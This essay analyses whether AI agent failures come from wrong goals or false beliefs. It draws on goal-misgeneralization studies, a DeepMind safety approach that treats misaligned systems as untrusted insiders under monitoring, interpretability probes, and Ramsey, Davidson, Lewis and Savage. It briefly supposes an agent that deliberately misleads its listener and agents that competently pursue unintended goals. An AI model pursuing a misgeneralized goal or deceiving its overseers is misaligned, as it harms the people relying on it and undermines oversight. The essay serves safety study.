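# Wrong goal or false belief: diagnosing agent failures when beliefs and desires are inferred together

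## Two explanations of one failure

People usually explain an agent's action by combining what it believed with what it wanted. A woman walks to the kitchen because she wants coffee and believes there is some there. She could also take the same walk because she wants to escape a phone call and believes the kitchen is quiet. This ambiguity becomes a practical problem when engineers investigate why an artificial agent, a computer system that chooses its own actions, failed in conditions it never encountered in training. The agent may have the wrong goal, or it may have the right goal and a false belief about its situation.

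Suppose developers train a robot to fetch medicine that is always in the right-hand cupboard. After training, someone moves the medicine to the left-hand cupboard, but the robot still goes to the right-hand one. The robot may have the wrong goal, in which case it wants to reach the right-hand cupboard and knows the medicine has moved. Or it may have a false belief, in which case it wants the medicine and believes the medicine is still in the right-hand cupboard. The robot's path is consistent with both explanations.

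Developmental psychologists have long used a similar scene in the false-belief task, which Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced in 1983. A character puts something away, someone else moves it while the character is out, and a child has to say where the character will look. *CogToM* (2026), a test of how well language models (AI systems that produce text) reason about minds, still includes such tasks. The child learns from the story what the character wants, so only the belief remains to be worked out. But nobody can tell the developers what the robot wants. They intended it to want the medicine, and they need to find out whether training had that effect.

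### Belief, desire and expected utility

Philosophers often separate belief from desire by "direction of fit". A belief is supposed to match the world, and a mismatch is a fault in the belief. With a desire, the agent acts to make the world match it. The *desire and motivation* page on PhilPapers, a philosophy bibliography, uses the labels "mind-to-world" for beliefs and "world-to-mind" for desires.

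The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a simple definition of desire, on which an organism desires whatever it is disposed to bring about. Critics object that this definition implies that people who stutter desire to stutter. Many philosophers therefore prefer a version that includes belief, on which an organism desires something if it is disposed to take whatever actions it believes are likely to bring it about. Under the simple definition, the robot wants to be at the right-hand cupboard, since it reliably ends up there. Under the amended definition, it may want to be at that cupboard, or it may want the medicine and wrongly believe it is there.

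Decision theory puts numbers on both states. A credence is a degree of belief expressed as a probability, from 0 to 1. A utility function gives each outcome a number for how much the agent wants it. To get the expected utility of an action, take each situation the agent might be in, multiply its credence in that situation by the utility of what the action would lead to there, and add up the results:

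EU(action) = Σ credence(situation) × utility(action in that situation)

An agent that is rational in this sense takes the action with the highest total. Say the robot has credence 0.9 that the medicine is on the right, and gives the medicine a utility of 10 and an empty cupboard 0. Then:

EU(go right) = 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9
EU(go left) = 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 10 = 1

Now take a robot with a far more accurate credence, only 0.1 that the medicine is on the right, which gives 10 to standing at the right-hand cupboard and 0 to standing at the left, whatever they hold:

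EU(go right) = 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 10 = 10
EU(go left) = 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 0 = 0

Both robots go right, and both are choosing sensibly by their own lights.

Many cases fall between these two explanations. Let p be the robot's credence that the medicine is on the right, keep the medicine's utility at 10, and let b be any extra utility the robot attaches to being at the right-hand cupboard. The expected utility is 10p + b for going right and 10(1 − p) for going left, so the robot goes right whenever b is greater than 10 − 20p. A robot with p = 0.3 and b = 5 therefore goes right. It would go left if its belief were fully correct (p = 0), and also if it attached no extra utility to the right-hand cupboard (b = 0). The failure required both a somewhat false belief and a somewhat wrong goal, so an investigator who blames only one will misdescribe it.

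An agent can also fail to act on its beliefs and desires. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, had a language model navigate a small text maze with a key, a locked door and a goal. In three cases, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and then moved into the wall anyway. They measure such lapses as the expected value of the best action under the agent's estimated belief minus the expected value of the action it took. This gap would be zero for both robots in the calculations above. In the maze, it averaged 0.467 when the model had to act at once and 0.268 when it could reason first.

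Those figures depend on how the researchers estimated the model's beliefs and values. They read its beliefs from its internal activations and inferred its values from its moves, using a fit that scores each move by the square it actually leads to. The inferred values therefore rest on an assumption about the model's beliefs, namely that it is right about its own position. Okcu and colleagues caution that their measurements do not identify the cause of each failure.

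### Goal misgeneralization and capability failure

A policy is the rule that gives an agent's action, or the probabilities of its actions, in each situation. In reinforcement learning, developers choose a reward function, which scores states and actions, and an algorithm adjusts the policy until it earns high scores. The medicine robot might earn one point per delivery. A perfect record would show that its policy suits the training conditions, but not that the robot's own utility function matches the developers' reward function.

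Conditions that differ from those of training are off-distribution. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026), which also formally defines goal misgeneralization, illustrates a shift to such conditions with an AI system that answers questions about the weather. The wind gauge at its station jams and shows "no wind" from then on. Once a capable system learns of the jam, it stops repeating the gauge's reading and estimates the wind from its other measurements. Moving the medicine is a similar shift, except that perhaps nobody has told the robot about it.

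Researchers usually divide off-distribution failures into capability failures, in which the agent no longer acts competently for any goal, and goal misgeneralization, in which it acts competently for a goal other than the intended one. In a capability failure, the robot might spin in the hallway or walk into the fridge. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) shows both kinds of failure in one agent. Training had rewarded the agent for visiting coloured spheres in the right order, which it could find by following an expert partner. When the researchers flipped its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, it skilfully followed that partner around the obstacles while its score fell further below zero.

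They classify the second result as goal misgeneralization, with following the partner as the unintended goal. A false belief could also explain it, if the agent wants the reward but wrongly believes its partner knows the order. The agent could observe the mounting penalties, which counts against this explanation but doesn't rule it out. An agent trained with reliable partners may never have learned to treat a penalty as evidence about its partner.

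The usual division between capability failures and goal failures has no obvious place for a competent agent with the intended goal and a false belief. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, say that capabilities roughly correspond to understanding how the environment works, and goals to the reward function. By that standard, a robot that has lost track of the medicine has a capability problem. Yet their opening example of goal misgeneralization is a game-playing agent trained with a coin in a fixed place. When the coin is elsewhere, the agent "might not recognize the coin" and heads competently for the wrong spot. Failing to recognize a coin is a mistake about what is there. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, use the same example and explain goal misgeneralization as a model drawing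 "incorrect general lessons" from its training data. Such a lesson can be a false belief, such as "medicine is always on the right."

One response is to define goals by behaviour alone. For Shah and colleagues, an agent's behaviour is consistent with a goal if it performs the corresponding task well, and the agent needs no inner representation of the goal or "desire" to pursue it. They also require that the agent be capable of the intended task, meaning that a little further tuning would get it to do the task well. Both cupboard robots could meet this definition, with reaching the right-hand cupboard as the misgeneralized goal. That fairly describes what they did, but it doesn't help predict what either would do if told where the medicine is.

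These failures are hard to classify even when belief is left aside. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) judged that nobody could yet show conclusively that the systems in the published examples had learned a goal that merely coincided with the intended one in training. It also noted that outside the laboratory a wrong goal may often come with a capability failure, which makes the two hard to separate.

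### Why the diagnosis matters

The two readings predict different behaviour once the agent has better information. After the robot sees the medicine in the left-hand cupboard, it should go left next time if it wanted the medicine all along, and right again if it wanted the right-hand cupboard. Even the failed trip can be informative, because a robot that wants the medicine has a reason to keep looking when it finds the right-hand cupboard empty, while one that wanted to reach that cupboard does not.

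They also call for different repairs. A better camera or an inventory system would help the robot with the false belief but not the other, which needs training in which going right doesn't always deliver the medicine. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) explain why in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, using an agent that plans with two learned components, one that predicts the results of its actions and one that scores the predicted results. Better predictions would probably reduce capability failures. But if the scoring is systematically off, better predictions can make matters worse, because the agent plans more competently toward the wrong goal.

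The possible harm also differs. Langosco and colleagues argue that an agent capably pursuing a wrong goal can reach arbitrarily bad states, whereas capability failures risk only accidents from incompetence. While its mistake lasts, a competent agent with a false belief can do as much damage as one with a wrong goal, but correcting the belief should stop the damage.

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, written at Google DeepMind, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) base their safety planning on a similar distinction. They separate "misalignment", in which an AI system knowingly causes harm its developer did not intend, from "mistakes", in which it does not know that harm will follow. Their example of a mistake is an agent running a power grid that overloads a transmission line because it is unaware that the line needs maintenance. For mistakes they recommend measures such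 as staged deployment and automatic checks on the system's actions. They do not discuss mistakes further, because ordinary safety engineering already makes severe harm from human mistakes very rare. For misalignment they recommend closer oversight in training, plus monitoring and access controls that treat the system as an untrusted insider. An engineer who misdiagnosed a wrong goal as a mistake would therefore choose the lighter safeguards. Their distinction does not quite match the one between goals and beliefs, however, because their idea of "knowing" covers a model that training has led to "honestly believe" that some harmful action is good.

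The cause of a failure is often unclear in ordinary use. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 20,574 real sessions with AI programming agents and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer had to correct the agent or push back. The agent had misread the code or the technical situation in 11.56% of episodes and what the developer wanted in 26.95%, though an episode could have more than one label. In 26.85% of episodes, the cause could not be determined from the log. On a sample of 100, two human annotators agreed about the cause 65% of the time, compared with 79% for the form the failure took.

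Misreading a request is hard to classify as a wrong goal or a false belief, because the agent ends up with the wrong objective through a false belief about a person. *AgentRx* (2026), a method for diagnosing agent failures from their logs, has one category for misinterpreting a tool's output and another for pursuing the wrong objective, and it reserves the second for agents that misunderstood the user's intent or constraints. A robot might want to do whatever the household wants and believe that the household wants it at the right-hand cupboard. Showing it the medicine on the left would not change where it goes, but telling it what the household wants would send it left. A test that gives the agent information therefore has to specify which belief it corrects.

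### What could favour one reading

A simpler ambiguity, easily confused with this one, would remain even if all the robot's beliefs were true. Throughout training, "fetch the medicine" and "reach the right-hand cupboard" required the same movements and earned the same reward, so the training record cannot show which goal the robot learned. Langosco and colleagues compare this to a known problem in inverse reinforcement learning, the practice of inferring a reward function from behaviour, where the same actions can be best under two reward functions that favour different actions in other situations. Moving the medicine helps distinguish the two goals because they then require different actions, but this works only if the robot knows about the move.

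| The robot | Medicine on the right, as in training | Medicine moved to the left | Medicine moved, and the robot has seen it there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants the medicine, has true beliefs | goes right | goes left | goes left |
| Wants the medicine, believes it is on the right | goes right | goes right | goes left |
| Wants the right-hand cupboard, has true beliefs | goes right | goes right | goes right |

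The harder problem is in the middle column, where a robot with the intended goal and a robot with the wrong one both go right. Frank Ramsey and Donald Davidson faced the same problem with people, whose beliefs and desires an observer must also work out together. If a robot's choices fit both a wrong goal with true beliefs and the intended goal with a false belief, what further observation or assumption would favour one explanation over the other?

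The last column distinguishes the two explanations only under further assumptions. Going right after the demonstration supports the wrong-goal explanation only to the extent that the robot saw the medicine, recognized it and remembered where it was. A robot with a faulty left camera could go right on every trial even if it wanted only the medicine. Going left supports the false-belief explanation only if the demonstration changed the robot's beliefs but not its goal. A robot drawn to whichever cupboard it last saw open would also go left.

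## Philosophical argument: Ramsey's measurement and Davidson's interpretation

Ramsey (1926), in *Truth and Probability*, wanted to measure numerically how strongly a person believes something. He doubted that feelings of conviction could provide the measure, since people often feel nothing about what they are surest of. He proposed to measure a belief by how far a person would act on it. But that also depends on how much the person cares about the result, so he needed a way to separate the strength of the belief from the strength of the desire.

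One of his examples shows the difficulty. A walker at a crossroads thinks one road is probably right, and sees someone across the fields who would know. How far will the walker go out of their way to ask? Let p be the walker's credence that the road is right, r the value of reaching the right destination, w the value of reaching the wrong one, and f(d) the cost of a detour of length d. Asking guarantees the right road, so it is worth r − f(d). Pressing on is worth pr + (1 − p)w. At the longest detour the walker would accept, these are equal, which gives:

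p = 1 − f(d) / (r − w)

Suppose the longest detour the walker will accept lowers the walker's utility by 20. If the right destination is worth 100 more than the wrong one, the walker's credence is 0.8. If it is worth only 50 more, the credence is 0.6. An observer who sees only the detour cannot tell whether the walker is more confident or just cares less about reaching the right destination.

The traditional way to measure belief was to find the lowest odds at which someone would accept a bet. Ramsey thought this basically sound but inexact. Extra money matters less to people who already have plenty, some people enjoy gambling for its own sake, and the offer of a bet may change what a person thinks. He compared the problem to "separating two different co-operating forces."

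### Ramsey's procedure

Ramsey only sketched his solution. *Ramsey's Representation Theorem* (Bradley, 2004) reconstructs it in four steps, all of which assume that the agent chooses whatever has the highest expected value, given its own credences and values. Ramsey admitted that psychologists had discarded this theory, but he thought it came close to the truth for deliberate choices and could still be useful, like Newtonian mechanics, even though it is false.

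The observer starts by finding an "ethically neutral" proposition, meaning that the agent values two possible worlds equally if they differ only in whether the proposition is true. The usual candidate is that a coin will land heads.

Next, the observer checks that the agent's credence in heads is one half. Take two prizes, X and Y, where the agent prefers X. One bet pays X on heads and Y on tails, and the other swaps the prizes. Let c be the agent's credence in heads and v(X) the value it gives to X. If the agent is indifferent between the bets, then:

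c × v(X) + (1 − c) × v(Y) = c × v(Y) + (1 − c) × v(X)

This simplifies to (2c − 1) × (v(X) − v(Y)) = 0. Since the agent does not value X and Y equally, c must be one half. The observer has found this credence without first measuring any values. The observer only needed to know that the agent prefers X to Y, which a choice between the two reveals.

This works only if the proposition is neutral. Suppose the observer replaces the coin with rain and offers an umbrella or nothing as the prizes. The agent values an umbrella at 9 in the rain and 1 in dry weather, and its credence in rain is 0.1. A bet that pays the umbrella if it rains adds 0.1 × 9 = 0.9 to the agent's expected utility, and a bet that pays the umbrella if it stays dry adds 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. The agent is therefore indifferent between the bets, and an observer who took rain to be neutral would wrongly infer that its credence in rain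 is one half.

With a suitable coin, the observer can build a scale of values. The end points are arbitrary, like the zero and the unit on a thermometer, so let X be worth 1 and Y be worth 0. An outcome the agent finds exactly as good as a coin toss between X and Y is then worth 0.5. One it finds exactly as good as a coin toss between X and that middle outcome is worth 0.75. The observer can keep halving the gaps until the scale is fine enough.

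Finally, the observer uses the scale to measure credences in other propositions, including ones the agent does care about. Suppose the agent is indifferent between getting Z for certain and a bet that pays X if proposition P is true and Y if it is false. Then:

credence(P) = (v(Z) − v(Y)) / (v(X) − v(Y))

We could apply Ramsey's method to the medicine robot. Suppose the prizes are deliveries to a patient the next day, and coin-toss bets have shown that the robot values a full course at 1, a large dose at 0.875, a small dose at 0.5 and nothing at 0. The robot is indifferent between a large dose for certain and a bet that delivers a full course if the medicine is in the right-hand cupboard and a small dose otherwise. Its credence that the medicine is on the right is therefore (0.875 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.75. If the medicine is actually on the left, the robot's mistaken belief explains why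 it went right.

If a robot only wanted to stand at the right-hand cupboard, the investigator would find out earlier, because the robot would not prefer a full course to nothing. Its bets on doses would therefore show nothing about its credences. To measure those, the investigator would have to offer bets with visits to the cupboard as prizes.

### The assumptions behind the measurement

Ramsey's procedure can therefore use an agent's choices to separate a wrong goal from a false belief, but only if we assume that the agent maximizes expected value. As Bradley points out, Ramsey was showing how to measure belief if that assumption holds, not trying to justify it.

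The assumption can be partly checked, because the credence should come out the same whichever prizes the observer uses. If it does not, Ramsey wrote, "the notion of the corresponding degree of belief becomes invalid." An investigator could repeat the robot's test with other doses, and conflicting credences would show that something in the set-up was wrong.

Using a neutral proposition requires an assumption about desire. Bradley notes that even a coin toss matters to someone with a bet on it, so no proposition is neutral in every respect. He therefore requires only that the proposition's truth make no difference to how the agent values other propositions, and thinks that some propositions come close enough. An outcome's value can also depend on the situation in which it occurs. Decision theorists call this state-dependent utility, and it causes problems well beyond Ramsey's method.

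The agent must also believe what the observer tells it about the bets. Ramsey imagined an experimenter with "the power of the Almighty" who could convince the subject of that power. The decision theorist Richard Jeffrey objected, as Bradley reports, that persuading someone that a coin toss will decide tomorrow's weather requires changing their beliefs about how the weather works. The measurement may then reflect the changed beliefs. To measure the robot's other beliefs, the investigator must assume that its beliefs about the bets are true, which requires it to understand and trust the offers.

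Even removing an option can change a belief. In *Radical Misinterpretation*, Elliott (2023) describes a cyclist, Karl, who sees another cyclist riding towards him in his lane. Karl would most like to change lanes. Failing that, he would rather continue and let the other rider go around him than stop. To confirm that he prefers continuing to stopping, an observer might make it impossible for him to change lanes. But when Karl discovers this, he may suppose that the other rider can't change lanes either, and stop. Only his belief about the other rider has changed, since his desires are the same.

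Bradley responds to Jeffrey by proposing that we ask people which of two possibilities they would prefer to be true, without pretending that anyone can bring them about. The subject must be able to understand the question and report its preferences, whereas merely watching choices, Bradley says, is "just as applicable to earthworms as to philosophers." An investigator could question a language model in this way, but its answers about itself may not be accurate.

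The record of an ordinary failure contains far less information than Ramsey's method requires. The robot made one choice, between options whose results it had to predict, and nobody offered it a bet. An investigator who calls its goal wrong on that basis must assume how the robot would have chosen in Ramsey's further bets.

### Davidson's third unknown

Donald Davidson, an American philosopher who had worked on decision theory in the 1950s, took Ramsey's problem as a model for understanding speech. In *Belief and the Basis of Meaning* (1974), he described a choice between gambles as depending on how much the agent values the outcomes and how likely it thinks they are. An observer who knew either one could work out the other, but observers start with neither. Davidson saw the same pattern in language, where speakers accept a sentence as true partly because of what they take it to mean and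 partly because of what they believe.

Speech therefore adds a third unknown, meaning, to belief and desire. Suppose the medicine robot says "the medicine is on the right" after someone has moved the medicine to the left. The robot may have a false belief. It may have learned to use "right" for the left-hand side and have a true belief. Or it may know where the medicine is and want to mislead its listener. An investigator who asks the robot what it believes has to work out what its words mean and why it is saying them.

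In *A Unified Theory of Thought, Meaning and Action*, Davidson tried to infer belief, desire and meaning together. His evidence was a speaker's preferences about which of two sentences should be true. From these preferences, an interpreter could in principle calculate how strongly the speaker believes each sentence and how much they want it to be true, before knowing what any of the sentences mean. The interpreter would then work out the meanings by noticing which events around the speaker lead them to accept which sentences.

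This, too, depends on the speaker being broadly rational. Carl Hempel had treated an agent's rationality as an empirical premise needed to explain its action. Davidson replied, in *Hempel on Explaining Action* (1976), that a reasonable degree of rationality is part of having beliefs and desires at all. Ramsey had called his psychological theory a useful approximation, but Davidson thought something like it must hold before anyone can attribute a belief or a goal. On this view, a robot whose movements made no sense under any combination of beliefs and goals would have no goal, so it could not have the wrong one. Its failure would resemble what AI researchers call a capability failure.

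Rationality still leaves many combinations open, so Davidson added a principle of charity. In *Radical Interpretation* (1973), he considered someone interpreting an unknown language without a dictionary. The interpreter has to assume that most of what the speakers accept as true is true, as far as the interpreter can judge. Davidson argued that a belief can be mistaken only against a background of correct beliefs. The robot can be wrong about where the medicine is only if it is right about much else, such as what medicine looks like and what a cupboard is. If it were wrong about all of that, its belief would not be about medicine.

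### What charity implies for a failing agent

Davidson meant the principle of charity for interpreting whole languages and lives, and it gives an odd result when applied to a single failure. Only the false-belief reading attributes a mistaken belief to the robot, so an interpreter who tried to make as many of its beliefs true as possible would choose the wrong-goal reading.

An interpreter could use the same rule to explain away almost any mistake. A man who puts salt in his coffee may believe it is sugar, or he may know it is salt and want salty coffee. An interpreter who cared only about attributing true beliefs would never have to conclude that an agent was mistaken, because the interpreter could always suppose that the agent wanted what it got. People don't interpret each other this way, because they also expect others to want sensible things.

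Davidson's principle of charity applies to desires as well as beliefs. In *Mental Events* (1970), he described the interpreter as trying to find the other person "a believer of truths, and a lover of the good." When an agent fails, these two aims conflict. Expecting its beliefs to be true favours the wrong-goal reading, while expecting its goals to be intelligible to the interpreter favours the false-belief reading, because fetching medicine for a patient makes more sense as an aim than standing at a cupboard. An investigator cannot determine from charity alone how much weight to give each expectation.

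It is also unclear whether charity about goals suits a trained machine. Adults usually want many of the same things, so a stranger who salts his coffee has probably made a mistake. An investigator who extended the same charity to a robot would be assuming that its training had worked.

### Lewis's constraints

The American philosopher David Lewis answered Davidson in 1974 with his own paper, *Radical Interpretation*. He imagined knowing every physical fact about a man named Karl and trying to work out Karl's beliefs, desires and meanings. Elliott sets out Lewis's two principles for beliefs and desires. Under "Rationalisation", Karl's beliefs and desires must give him good reasons for what he does, so that his action has the highest expected utility. Under Lewis's version of "Charity", Karl should believe and desire what he ought to, given the life he has had.

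Unlike Davidson's, Lewis's Charity compares Karl's beliefs with his evidence. Lewis suggested that some shared way of learning should roughly lead us from our evidence to our beliefs, and Karl from his evidence to his beliefs. Likewise, some shared set of basic values should lead to our desires given our beliefs, and to Karl's desires given his. A false belief therefore doesn't count against an interpretation if Karl's evidence was misleading.

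Lewis later replaced these with principles of "fit" and "humanity". A credence function P and a utility function U fit an agent if, after any evidence it might receive, the agent would take the action with the highest expected utility, using U and the credences P gives when updated on that evidence. This includes evidence the agent never gets.

Suppose the robot starts with credence 0.9 that the medicine is on the right, but its camera then shows medicine on the left. If it thinks such an image has probability 0.95 when the medicine is on the left and 0.01 when it is on the right, its credence in "right" falls to 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.095), or about 0.09. A robot that wants the medicine would now go left, so going right again does not fit this combination of beliefs and desires.

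However, fit cannot always distinguish a false belief from a wrong goal. A stubborn robot might want the medicine but think the image equally likely wherever the medicine is. Its credence would then stay at 0.9, and it would go right. If it treats every other sign of the move in the same way, it will always behave like a robot that wants to be at the right-hand cupboard. Lewis accepted that principles of fit would leave many such ties.

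Lewis used a principle of humanity to break ties between interpretations. The interpreter should look for attitudes that would be "reasonable for one who has lived the life that she has lived." This limits which basic desires the interpreter can attribute, and Lewis thought a basic craving for a saucer of mud would be unintelligible. It also limits how agents can be supposed to learn from evidence, which counts against interpreting the robot as stubborn. And it rules out patched-together goals, such as wanting the medicine during training and the right-hand cupboard afterwards.

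In training, though, every trip to the right-hand cupboard earned the robot a reward, so a desire to go there might be as reasonable for it as a desire for medicine. To choose between these desires, an investigator needs to know what goals this kind of training tends to produce. Lewis relied on folk psychology, our everyday understanding of other people, which offers little guidance about that.

| How the interpreter assigns beliefs and goals | The robot had no sign that the medicine moved | The robot clearly saw the medicine on the left |
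|---|---|---|
| Makes as many beliefs true as possible | wrong goal | wrong goal |
| Expects the goal the developers intended | false belief | false belief |
| Expects beliefs that suit the evidence and goals that suit the robot's history, as Lewis did | false belief, with the goal left open | wrong goal |

Under Lewis's approach, a robot with no sign of the move presumably believes that the medicine is still on the right, whatever it wants, so its trip to the right is no evidence about its goal. Once it has clearly seen the medicine on the left, a second trip to the right is evidence against its having the intended goal.

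Elliott defends Lewis's constraints against what he regards as misreadings. Anandi Hattiangadi has likened them to voters, one ranking interpretations by Karl's evidence, another by his behaviour and a third by how natural the contents are. Elliott objects that voters who judge evidence and behaviour separately will ignore what Karl would have done with different evidence. Karl may fear clowns even if he never sees one, because he would run if he did. Elliott also rejects the common idea that Lewis wanted to make Karl as rational as possible, since ordinary people expect each other to make some mistakes. He blames Lewis's 1974 paper for much of the confusion.

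Elliott's defence makes the theory more useful for diagnosing failures because it points investigators to tests that change the agent's evidence. The theory is still not a procedure, since Lewis only outlined his principles, as Elliott acknowledges. Lewis also judged an inner state by the role it typically plays across the agent's whole kind, so Karl could desire fame even if the best interpretation of him alone would not include that desire. A robot's kind might be its exact copies, every robot with the same design, or every robot with the same training. An investigator who chose a different group could reach a different verdict on the same failure.

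### Ignorance and indeterminacy

An investigator who cannot choose between the two readings may lack evidence, or there may be no fact about which is right. Lack of evidence is much more common. Ramsey pointed out that arsenic is poisonous even if nobody ever eats it, and he thought of beliefs in the same way, as states that would lead to certain actions in suitable circumstances. A robot that has not yet seen the medicine on the left may already be disposed to go left if it saw it. If so, there is a fact about how the robot would respond, but the investigator hasn't observed it.

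The stubborn robot is a harder case, because it and the robot that wants the cupboard would behave alike whatever they saw. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, notes that Davidson's interpreter works from behaviour alone, while Lewis's can use all the physical facts. On Elliott's reading, Davidson held that having a belief or desire just is being interpretable from behaviour alone. If two interpretations met all of Davidson's standards equally well, no further fact would then make one right and the other wrong. Davidson compared such differences to measuring temperature in Fahrenheit or Celsius, where different numbers record the same facts.

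That comparison is less convincing for the two robots. If engineers repaired the part that processes camera images, the stubborn robot would start going left, while the robot that wants the cupboard would keep going right. Switching between Fahrenheit and Celsius never changes a prediction about what will happen after a repair. If the robots contain parts that engineers could alter separately like this, they differ in a way that their ordinary behaviour does not reveal.

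Lewis could allow for such a difference, since he described himself as "a robust realist about beliefs and desires" and took them to be inner causes of behaviour. But in his 1974 paper, he held that if several interpretations tie for best, it is indeterminate which of them is true. He conjectured that only one interpretation could satisfy his principles perfectly, and said that if this was wrong, he must have left out some constraint.

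A claim that there is no fact about a robot's goal therefore needs much more support than a claim not to know it. The investigator would have to show that the readings fit the robot's behaviour equally well whatever evidence it might receive and, unless only behaviour counts, that they fit its internal workings equally well too.

### Beliefs and goals in AI systems

*Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024) applies these ideas to AI. It discusses interpretationism, the view that a system has beliefs and desires if and only if they explain its behaviour well. A good explanation predicts accurately, covers a wide range of circumstances and makes its predictions easy to derive. An apple's desire to reach the ground is a simple explanation of its fall but a poor one, because we have no independent way to tell when the apple will have that desire.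 Lederman and Mahowald think interpretationists have a case for attributing beliefs and desires to language models, because a full account of the models' internal calculations would be too unwieldy to use.

By these standards, both readings of the robot's failed trip are accurate and simple, so an interpretationist would have to compare how well they predict what it does elsewhere. The failure may also involve neither a false belief nor a wrong goal. Lederman and Mahowald point out that people shiver and make slips of the tongue, which biology explains better than their desires do. One trip to the wrong cupboard could be a similar slip.

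In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein quote the philosopher Robert Stalnaker's definitions of desire and belief. He defines desire in terms of belief, much as the amended definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia does. He defines belief as a tendency to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires, "whatever they are", if the belief were true. Because the definitions are circular, the robot that wants the medicine and the robot that wants the cupboard both satisfy them.

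Goldstein and Levinstein contrast interpretationism with representationalism, which requires internal states that stand for things in the world and play the right part in producing behaviour. They expect representationalists to have an easier time with language models, because researchers have complete access to the models' internals. They still think it is an open question whether these models have beliefs and desires, partly because small changes in a prompt can greatly change what a model does.

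The demand for internal evidence also has a precedent in criticism of Ramsey. Ramsey compared belief to electric current, which physicists measured by its effects while they could only guess at its nature. Suppes (2006), in *Ramsey's Psychological Theory of Belief*, replies that James Clerk Maxwell was not satisfied with knowing electricity only by its effects and wanted to know the underlying mechanism. Suppes argues that if we know beliefs only by their effects, they remain an unknown cause and we have no satisfactory way to identify them.

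Chalmers sets AI research the goal of "propositional interpretability", which means explaining a system in terms of attitudes such as belief and desire towards particular propositions. This requires more than finding that a system represents a war, because believing that a war has started is very different from aiming to start one. His version of Lewis's problem starts with the computational facts, including a network's weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history, and relevant facts about its surroundings. The ideal result would be a "thought log", a running record of what the system believes and wants. For a chess program, the log might include the goal of winning and a credence of 0.8 that a certain move will win.

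Lewis did not regard interpreting Karl as a practical task, because nobody knows enough about a person's brain. Chalmers thinks AI gives researchers an advantage, since they can inspect a network almost completely and test it under many conditions. In one current method, researchers train a small classifier, called a probe, to read some fact from a network's activations. A probe shows that the activations carry information about the fact. To show that the network uses this information, researchers can change the activations and check whether its behaviour changes to match.

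Chalmers cautions that probes apply to states like belief and do not obviously extend to goals. Training a probe requires correctly labelled examples. Researchers can check where the medicine is and label the robot's activations accordingly, but they have no independent way to label what the robot wants. Even so, a good measure of belief could help to identify a goal, because, as Davidson observed, someone who knows what an agent believes can work out its values from its choices. If a robot's activations indicate that it believes the medicine is on the left and it goes right, a wrong goal becomes more likely, provided that those activations guide its movements.

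Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, doubt that probes can identify even a system's beliefs. People sometimes accept a claim, meaning they act on it, without believing it. A robot might go right because checking both cupboards takes time, although it is far from sure that the medicine is there. Acceptance tends to vary with the stakes, while belief responds to evidence and should be steadier across contexts. They argue that present probes are too coarse to detect this difference, and that researchers need to vary the stakes and the evidence and observe what the system does. They suspect that desire will need similar tests, and that even perfect access to a model's internals may be neither necessary nor sufficient to establish what it wants.

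## Decision theory: when preferences fix both probability and utility

Ramsey only sketched his method. Leonard Savage, an American statistician, worked out a fuller theory in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). Its central result is a representation theorem: if an agent's preferences obey certain axioms, there is a probability function and a utility function such that the agent always prefers the option with the higher expected utility. If only one such pair fits, an observer who knew every preference could apparently work out both what the agent believes and what it wants.

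Savage proved that a perfectly coherent agent's choices fit only one probability function if the representation must take a particular form. Without that restriction, the same choices fit many combinations of belief and desire.

### Savage's theorem

Savage described decisions in terms of states, consequences and acts. A state is one way the world might be, such as the medicine being in the right-hand cupboard. A consequence is something that might happen to the agent, and an act assigns a consequence to every state. "Go right" is the act that yields medicine if the medicine is on the right and an empty cupboard if it is on the left. Savage assumed that the agent can rank all possible acts, including many that nobody could offer it.

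His axioms require this ranking to be complete and free of cycles. Another axiom, the sure-thing principle, says that if two acts have the same consequence in some states, changing that shared consequence must not reverse the agent's preference between them. For example, suppose a power cut would leave the robot with a flat battery whichever trip it took. If a power cut would instead leave it with a full battery on either trip, its choice between the trips should stay the same.

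Two more axioms connect preferences to beliefs. Under Savage's third axiom, an agent that prefers one consequence to another must also prefer it given any event that can affect its choices. Under the fourth, an agent that would rather bet on one event than on another for a given prize must keep that preference when the prize changes. Otherwise its bets would not consistently show which event it considers more likely. The remaining axioms are more technical, though one requires only that the agent not be indifferent to everything.

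Given these axioms, the agent prefers act f to act g exactly when:

Σ p(s) × u(f(s)) > Σ p(s) × u(g(s))

Here f(s) is the consequence of f in state s. (Savage's axioms need infinitely many states, so the sum is strictly an integral.) The probability function p is unique, and the utility function u is unique except that the observer can choose its zero and unit.

In this formula, utility is state-independent, meaning that a consequence is worth the same whatever else is true. Savage's axioms guarantee that some state-independent utility function fits the agent's preferences. *Do bets reveal beliefs?* (Baccelli, 2015) emphasizes that this function may not be the agent's own, because other utility functions fit equally well when paired with other probabilities.

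### Trading probability against utility

To find these alternatives, let utility depend on the state as well as the consequence, and write it u(s, x). An act's expected utility is then a sum of products, p(s) × u(s, x), one for each state. Now choose any positive number k(s) for each state, multiply the probability by it and divide the utility by it:

p(s) × u(s, x) = [p(s) × k(s)] × [u(s, x) / k(s)]

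The products have not changed. The new probabilities may not add up to 1, so divide each of them by their total, K = Σ p(s)k(s):

p′(s) = p(s)k(s) / K
u′(s, x) = u(s, x) / k(s)

Every act's expected utility is now 1/K times what it was. Since K is positive, the acts keep the same order, and so the preferences don't change. Baccelli notes that the economist Edi Karni has often made this observation.

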